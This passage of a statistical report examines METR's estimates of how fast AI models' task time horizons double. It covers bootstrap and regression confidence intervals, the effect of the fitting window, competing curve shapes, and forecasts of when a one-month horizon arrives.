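The pattern with two separate groups comes closest to the published figure. Independent errors could also produce that figure, but only if each early horizon had a standard error of about 1.2 doublings, which is more than a factor of five either way at 95% confidence. An error that large is hard to believe for GPT-3, which has the best-supported horizon of the three.

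The same problem exists on a smaller scale among models from 2023 onward. In METR's TH1.1 fit for that period, independent errors of half a doubling would give the slope a standard error of 7%. The published interval implies 10%, so the errors can't be mostly shared by all the models. GPT-4 0314's horizon depends largely on tasks of a few minutes and Claude Opus 4.5's on tasks of several hours. If the tasks drawn at one of those lengths happen to be easy, one end of the line moves and the other barely changes.

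The trend's confidence interval depends on whether every model gets the same draw of tasks. METR's March post describes the bootstrap as "done independently for each LLM" (large language model). Separate draws would be fine for one model's interval, but for the trend from 2019 they would remove the errors that models share and make the interval too narrow. The phrase may mean only that METR fits each model's curve separately within a common draw. The width of the published interval and the original paper's argument about easy tasks both suggest a common draw.

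### Five families at the early end

The early horizons depend on only five SWAA families. A typical draw includes about three of the five, and any one family, such as arithmetic, is missing from roughly a third of draws. If GPT-2 is much better at choosing files than at arithmetic, its horizon will depend heavily on which families are drawn.

That variation belongs in the interval, but five families are too few to estimate it well. For a simple average over five groups, the bootstrap's standard error is about 11% too small, and an interval with the usual small-sample correction would be about 1.6 times as wide as the bootstrap interval. The early horizons are not simple averages, but METR's interval probably understates how much they would change with a new set of short tasks. The problem is much smaller for the later models because HCAST has 46 families.

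If METR's code draws task families from a single pool covering all three suites, roughly 50 of the 10,000 samples will contain no SWAA tasks. In those samples, GPT-2 and GPT-3 have no successes, so the fit cannot estimate their horizons. This would have little effect on the published interval, because METR discards the 250 lowest and 250 highest results.

### Two other ways to measure the uncertainty

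The standard error from ordinary regression depends on how far the releases scatter around the line. Its calculation uses the measured horizons as given and treats each release's distance from the line as independent random variation.

A bootstrap over models would instead draw releases with replacement and keep the task results fixed. The jackknife approximates this by dropping one release at a time and combining the resulting changes in slope. The table compares the three methods on the March 2025 fit. The regression and jackknife figures are new calculations from METR's time horizons.

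| Method | What varies | Standard error of the slope | 95% interval for the doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's bootstrap | Task families, tasks and runs | about 10% | 171 to 249 days |
| Ordinary regression | Each release's distance from the line | 4.7% | 192 to 237 days |
| Jackknife | Which releases are in the fit | 5.6% | 188 to 243 days |

The regression interval is about half as wide as METR's because it doesn't account for errors that tilt the line. For example, if all eight later horizons were twice as long as they should be, most of that error would change the slope. Only about a fifth of the variation it creates would remain as scatter around the line, so the line would seem to fit nearly as well as before.

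Regression also assumes that the releases are independent, which is doubtful. From GPT-4o to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the models move fairly steadily from 0.8 doublings below the line to 0.5 above it. An accelerating trend would produce this pattern, but random scatter rarely would. Three of those six models are also successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, so a strength in one probably carries over to the next.

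A full bootstrap over models would give a wider spread of doubling times than the jackknife suggests, because some samples would leave out the early releases. About 35% of samples would leave out GPT-2, and 11% would leave out both GPT-2 and GPT-3. Without those two, the original data give a doubling time of 181 days, which is below the jackknife interval. About 3% of samples would also leave out GPT-3.5, so their trend would start in 2023.

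The interval from a bootstrap over models is also harder to interpret as a range for the true rate of progress. METR could write another set of tasks, but nobody can rerun the history of AI with other releases. The frontier models are not a random sample either, since each one is in the fit because it beat all the models before it. Resampling them is still useful for finding out how much the slope depends on a few releases.

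For the trend from 2019, leaving out the variation between releases makes little difference. Adding the regression error to METR's bootstrap error, as if they were independent, raises the standard error only from 10% to 11% and widens the interval to roughly 168 to 255 days. Even that interval is probably too wide, because some of the scatter around the line comes from the choice of tasks, which the bootstrap already covers. But in the TH1.1 fit from 2023, the regression error is 11% of the slope, about as large as the bootstrap error, so adding the two would raise the standard error to about 15%.

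### Changing one ingredient at a time

Kwa and colleagues also include a figure showing how the forecast date for a one-month horizon changes when they vary the tasks, runs, models, task weights and human times one at a time.

For individual horizons, the choice of tasks matters most, as METR concluded in its March post. METR's bootstrap gives a larger standard error than the jackknife for the slope from 2019, which suggests the same is true there.

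Variation between runs adds much less uncertainty than the choice of tasks, so the published intervals are misleading when METR tests a model twice on the same tasks. GPT-4o's intervals under the old and new testing software overlap substantially (4.2 to 18.1 minutes and 2.8 to 12.4 minutes), even though a task-by-task comparison found a significant difference in its scores. METR notes that the intervals overstate the variation between runs because they include uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

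Changing the weights has little effect on the trend. The figure includes a version that weights every task equally, regardless of how many similar tasks are in its family. Kwa and colleagues found that the fit was not sensitive to this choice, to the penalty on steep success curves, or to giving some releases more weight than others in the regression. Using the 80% horizon instead of the 50% horizon changed the doubling time only from 212 to 213 days. They ran many of these checks on a slightly earlier version of the analysis and used the results to choose their final method.

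Random errors in the human times also had minimal impact, according to METR's January note. The analysis adds a separate random error to each task's time, and these errors tend to cancel out when a horizon depends on many tasks. A convention that multiplies all the human times by the same factor does not change the slope either. For example, using arithmetic rather than geometric means of the human times would have made the averages about 25% longer.

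An error that affects only the long tasks would not cancel out. The note credits this point to Tom Cunningham, a METR colleague, who observed that most of the longer tasks have no timed human attempts. If METR's staff consistently overestimated or underestimated how long those tasks take, the newest horizons would all be wrong in the same direction, and METR could misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025. The bootstrap would not reveal the error, because every draw uses the same estimated times.

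## What changes when the fitting window changes

METR's bootstrap resamples the tasks but keeps the list of releases fixed, so its intervals don't reflect how the estimate changes with the start date of the fit. Starting the TH1.1 fit in 2023 instead of 2019 shortens the doubling time by a third.

The table collects METR's estimates by fitting window. The last column divides the width of the interval by the estimate.

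| Releases in the fit | Task suite | Doubling time (days) | 95% confidence interval | Relative width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onward | TH1 | 196 | 162 to 223 | 31% |
| 2019 onward | Hybrid of TH1 and TH1.1 | 196 | none published | |
| 2023 onward | TH1 | 165 | 129 to 211 | 50% |
| 2023 onward | TH1.1 | 131 | 107 to 161 | 41% |
| 2024 onward | TH1 | 109 | none published | |
| 2024 onward | TH1.1 | 89 | none published | |
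| Public models up to November 2026 | TH2 | 110 | – | |

The first six rows come from METR's January 2026 update. The last comes from Kinniment and colleagues.

The interval for TH1 from 2019 starts at 162 days, and the interval for TH1.1 from 2023 ends at 161. This lack of overlap is not a proper test of whether the two rates differ, because the fits share most of their releases and many of their tasks. Ordinary regression provides a rough test. When one fit contains all the releases of another, the variance of the difference between their slopes is the difference between the slopes' variances. By that rule, the hybrid slope and the TH1.1 slope from 2023 are about 2.4 standard errors apart. If horizons had grown at one constant rate since 2019, a gap that large would appear about 3% of the time. The calculation ignores errors from the choice of tasks, so the evidence that the rates differ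 is somewhat weaker than this figure suggests.

### How much precision the early releases add

On TH1, dropping GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 reduces the fit from seventeen releases to fourteen and cuts Sxx, a measure of the spread of release dates, from 60 to 8. If the releases scattered equally widely around both lines, the standard error of the slope, in doublings per year, would grow by a factor of 2.7. As a share of the slope, it would grow by a factor of 2.3, because the line fitted from 2023 is steeper.

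The actual regression error rises by a factor of 1.8, from 4.1% of the slope to 7.3%. This is less than expected because the fourteen later releases are closer to their fitted line (0.46 doublings away, on average) than the seventeen releases are to theirs (0.59). METR's published interval widens less, by a factor of 1.6, from 31% of the estimate to 50%.

The published interval widens less because it also accounts for chance differences in difficulty between the SWAA tasks and the longer ones, which affect the slope of the line fitted to the longer window. Dropping the three early models removes their leverage on the slope, but also this source of error.

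A simple calculation shows how large the two parts might be. METR's intervals on TH1 imply that the slope has a standard error of about 8.4% when the fit starts in 2019 and 12.7% when it starts in 2023. Independent errors of 0.8 of a doubling in each model's horizon would account for the whole 12.7%, but would produce only 5.5% in the longer fit. A mismatch between SWAA and the longer tasks, with a standard error of about two thirds of a doubling, would account for the rest of the 8.4%. A mismatch of that size is plausible because the suite has only five families of short tasks.

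Among the fits from 2023, the interval is narrower on TH1.1 than on TH1, mainly because TH1.1 has more tasks and so measures each model more precisely. But the releases are further from a straight line on TH1.1, so a constant doubling time fits them less well. The regression error is 11% of the slope, compared with 7% on TH1.

### The estimates from 2024 onward

METR's doubling times from 2024 onward, 109 days on TH1 and 89 days on TH1.1, are harder to interpret than its others because the dates and horizons used in these calculations don't reproduce them. Fitting the frontier releases from 2024 onward gives 132 days on TH1 and 96 days on TH1.1. The same data reproduce METR's doubling times from 2019 onward and from 2023 onward to within half a day.

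Fitting only the five frontier releases of 2024, from GPT-4o in May to o1 in December, gives doubling times of 111 and 88 days. These are close enough to METR's figures to suggest that METR may have used only the 2024 models, without those of 2025. If so, its figures are based on less than seven months of releases.

Estimates for this period have been unstable, whichever releases METR used. The first version of the paper by Kwa and colleagues gave a doubling time of 104 days for the 2024 models, and the revised version gives 143 days.

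Even the first few months of the fitting window can affect the estimate. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, compared with about 210 historically. Its 2024 figure is far above METR's, likely because of slow progress between November 2023 and May 2024, when the record on TH1 rose only from 8.5 minutes to 9.2. A line from GPT-4 1106, which held the record when 2024 began, to o1 includes that period and gives a doubling time of 174 days, while a regression on models released in 2024 starts after it.

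The rough interval given here for the fit from 2024 is this report's own calculation, based on METR's interval for the fit from 2023. Independent errors of about 0.7 of a doubling per model would produce METR's published TH1.1 interval of 107 to 161 days. With errors of that size, the nine releases from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.5 give a doubling time of 96 days, with a 95% interval of 77 to 129 days. Adding the scatter of the releases around the line widens the interval only to 75 to 133 days.

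The interval may be too wide, since models with similar horizons probably share more of their errors. Still, a range of about 75 to 135 days is a fairer summary of the evidence from 2024 onward than a single figure of 89 days. For the five releases of 2024 alone, the same method gives a very wide interval of 51 to 311 days.

### The average pace and the recent pace

The start date affects both the precision of the slope and what it measures. A longer window gives a more precise estimate, but a fit from 2019 estimates the average pace over almost seven years, while a fit from 2024 estimates the pace of the last two.

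The least-squares slope is a weighted average of the growth rates between successive releases, with weights that depend only on the release dates. In the hybrid fit, growth before the start of 2024 gets 75% of the weight and growth since then gets 25%. Growth from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 alone gets 28%, while all growth after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, including the rise in time horizon from one hour to more than five, gets 5%. In the TH1.1 fit, which starts in 2023, growth since the start of 2024 gets 77%.

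These weights matter because the pace has changed. In the hybrid series, the five releases before 2024 have a doubling time of 255 days, and the nine since then have a doubling time of 96 days. The long fit gives 196 days, which lies between the two and describes neither period. METR's interval for the long trend on TH1, 162 to 223 days, excludes both the 255-day and the 96-day doubling times. More tasks would narrow that interval but would not bring it closer to the current pace.

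The scatter around the line also suggests that the pace changed. It falls from 1.0 doubling in the hybrid fit from 2019 to 0.74 in the TH1.1 fit from 2023 and 0.31 in the fit from 2024, whereas with one constant rate it should stay about the same when early releases are dropped. The smaller scatter is why the regression error of the 2024 fit is only 6% of its slope, smaller than in the fit from 2023, although its releases cover much less time.

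Epoch AI tested the change more formally in April 2026. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier results in each data series, predicted the later results, then added one more result to the fit and repeated. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions for METR's horizons on TH1.1 and for two other measures. Reasoning models had a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

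METR's published horizons show the same pattern. The doubling time is 105 days for the six frontier reasoning models from o1-preview to Claude Opus 4.5, and 240 days for the other five frontier releases since 2023. When the fitting window opens shortly before the one-off jump, the fit treats the jump as steady growth. This may be why the fit from 2024 gives a doubling time of 96 days, shorter than the 105 days for the reasoning models alone.

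Another weakness of ordinary regression is that it counts each release equally, so periods with many releases influence the result more. Epoch AI repeated the analysis with daily values interpolated between releases, and its main conclusions held. However, it could not determine a precise growth rate, because several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well. A fourth measure, based on machine-learning puzzles that allow a model only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

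The long window could still be the better guide to the future if the recent pace is temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, an online post on the January 2026 update, estimates that horizons now grow about tenfold a year (a doubling time of 110 days), compared with about threefold before 2024 (230 days). The post predicts a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizeable share of spending on computing power and can no longer grow so fast.

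Kwa and colleagues raise a similar possibility, that training models to act as agents gave a one-time boost. On balance, they expect both such training and AI's contribution to research to speed up the trend. METR's November 2026 estimate of a 110-day doubling time matches the tenfold rate, so no slowdown had appeared by then.

### Four curves through the same data

All the fits above assume a constant doubling time within their window. Moss's February 2026 reanalysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, dropped that assumption. It compared four shapes for the growth of ability over time, using TH1.1 results for models up to GPT-5.2 (December 2025): a straight line, which means a constant doubling time; a quadratic, which accelerates; a power law, which can accelerate or slow down; and an S-shaped curve, which levels off.

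The four differed by at most about six points in their scores for predictive accuracy, too little to choose between them. Moss's doubling time of 4.3 months, which assumes the straight line, has a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1 months. Moss considers that interval too narrow because the analysis treats the human times as exact.

The forecasts differ much more than the fits. The straight line reaches a one-month horizon in September 2028 on average, the power law in January 2028 and the quadratic in November 2027. For a horizon of 125 years, the dates are July 2032, June 2030 and December 2029. The S-shaped curve almost never reaches either horizon. METR gives a good reason to distrust that last result. While growth shows no sign of slowing, small differences in the data can produce very different ceilings for the curve.

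Moss's dates are not directly comparable with METR's forecasts because Moss appears to use a calendar month of about 730 hours, while METR uses a month of 167 working hours. METR's line from 2023 reaches 167 hours in October 2027 and 730 hours in July 2028. Only the July 2028 date is inside the interval for Moss's straight line.

A METR researcher replied that METR has data back to 2019 and that the other curves would probably fit the earlier trend badly. The researcher guessed that a straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole range best. Moss then refitted the curves to all the models, combining TH1 and TH1.1, and the scores came even closer together, within about three points. Moss also reported that the models before Claude 3.5 Sonnet create a visible kink, which a single smooth curve fits poorly.

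The scores may be close because of how Moss set up the comparison. Each curve gives the expected ability of a model released on a given date, and a separate term lets each model be better or worse than expected. Once a model's results on most tasks have determined its estimated ability, the curve hardly affects the prediction for one more task, so a score based on individual task results would be a weak test of the curve.

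A more direct test is to fit the curves to the horizons themselves. The table shows least-squares fits of a straight line and a quadratic, with and without the three early releases. GPT-2's measured horizon is 2.4 seconds.

| Curve and releases | Scatter (doublings) | Doubling time in November 2025 (days) | Horizon implied for GPT-2 | Date of a 167-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, 2023 onward | 0.74 | 130 | 0.03 seconds | October 2027 |
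| Quadratic, 2023 onward | 0.47 | 74 | about 100 hours | September 2026 |
| Straight line, 2019 onward | 1.01 | 197 | 1.2 seconds | April 2029 |
| Quadratic, 2019 onward | 0.62 | 111 | 3.4 seconds | April 2027 |

The reply is right that the early releases help distinguish the curves. The quadratic fitted from 2023 onward bends so sharply that its lowest point falls in late 2022, and extending it back gives GPT-2 a horizon of about 100 hours. The same quadratic also predicted a one-month horizon by September 2026, which did not happen. Including the early releases produces a much gentler curve, whose doubling time in November 2025 is 111 days instead of 74.

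The guess that a straight line would be among the best fits was less accurate. From 2019 onward, the quadratic leaves about a third as much squared error as the straight line. The quadratic isn't a good description either. It implies a doubling time of almost three years at GPT-2's release, but GPT-3 came out only fifteen months later with a horizon nearly four times as long. Two straight lines, one before 2024 and one after, fit better than both, with a scatter of 0.37. Choosing the break after seeing the data makes this fit look better than it should, but the break agrees with the kink that Moss saw. All these comparisons assume that SWAA and the longer tasks form one scale.

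### Forecasts of a one-month horizon

The choice of window matters most for long forecasts. Kwa and colleagues give an example that starts from o1's horizon of 39 minutes and a doubling time of 218 days. A one-month horizon is then about eight doublings, or 4.8 years, away. Halving o1's horizon would delay that milestone by 0.6 years, but doubling the doubling time would delay it by 4.8 years.

The paper's revised 2025 version forecasts a one-month horizon in mid-2029 if the trend since 2019 continues. The 80% interval is about two years wide and starts in mid-2028. The paper gives its end as mid-2030 in one place and mid-2031 in another, but the stated width fits mid-2030. If progress instead follows the trend of 2024 and 2025, the paper gives a 50% chance that the one-month horizon arrives in late 2026 or 2027. It expresses little confidence in this second forecast because the 2024 and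 2025 trend rests on only seven frontier models.

Refitting METR's published horizons up to o3 gives almost the same forecasts. The trend fitted to the twelve releases from 2019 onward doubles every 207 days and is projected to reach 167 hours in July 2029. The trend fitted to only the seven releases from 2024 onward doubles every 115 days and is projected to reach 167 hours in June 2027. The next table extends both trends to later dates and compares them with METR's measurements.

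| Date | Line from 2019 | Line from 2024 | METR's measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 November 2025 | 1.9 hours | 5.6 hours | 4.8 hours on TH1, 5.3 on TH1.1 (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| 5 February 2026 | 2.4 hours | 8.6 hours | about 12 hours on TH1.1 (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| 20 November 2026 | 6.2 hours | 49 hours | up to 27 hours on TH2 |

The long line was too low every time, by factors of about 2.5 to 5. The short line was always within a factor of two, too low once and too high twice. The last comparison is the least certain, because the tasks in TH2 may be harder for their length than those in the suite used for the forecast.

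Starting the fitting window in 2023 would have improved a forecast made in spring 2025 very little. That fit gives a doubling time of 189 days and a forecast time horizon of 2.3 hours for November 2025, because GPT-4 0314 raised the early end of the fitted line and only nine releases were available.

The trend fitted to the short window succeeded partly by luck. With independent errors of 0.8 of a doubling per model, its doubling time could have been anywhere from about 70 to 280 days. But the narrow interval around the long trend was still a poor reason to prefer the later date, because it reflected METR's uncertainty about the average pace since 2019, while the forecast depended on the pace after 2025.

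In January, Cotra's median forecast was a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026. Extending the long-run trend gave her somewhat less than 20 hours, but she raised her median because the recent pace might be faster. Her 20th percentile was about 15 hours and her 80th about 40. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to her median.

The choice of fitting window now makes less difference to the forecast date of a one-month horizon, because much less growth remains. Going from the 27 hours METR measured in November to 167 hours, or one month, takes about 2.6 doublings. A doubling time of 110 days puts that in September 2027, and one of 196 days puts it in April 2028. These dates are about seven months apart, while the two forecasts from 2025 were more than two years apart.
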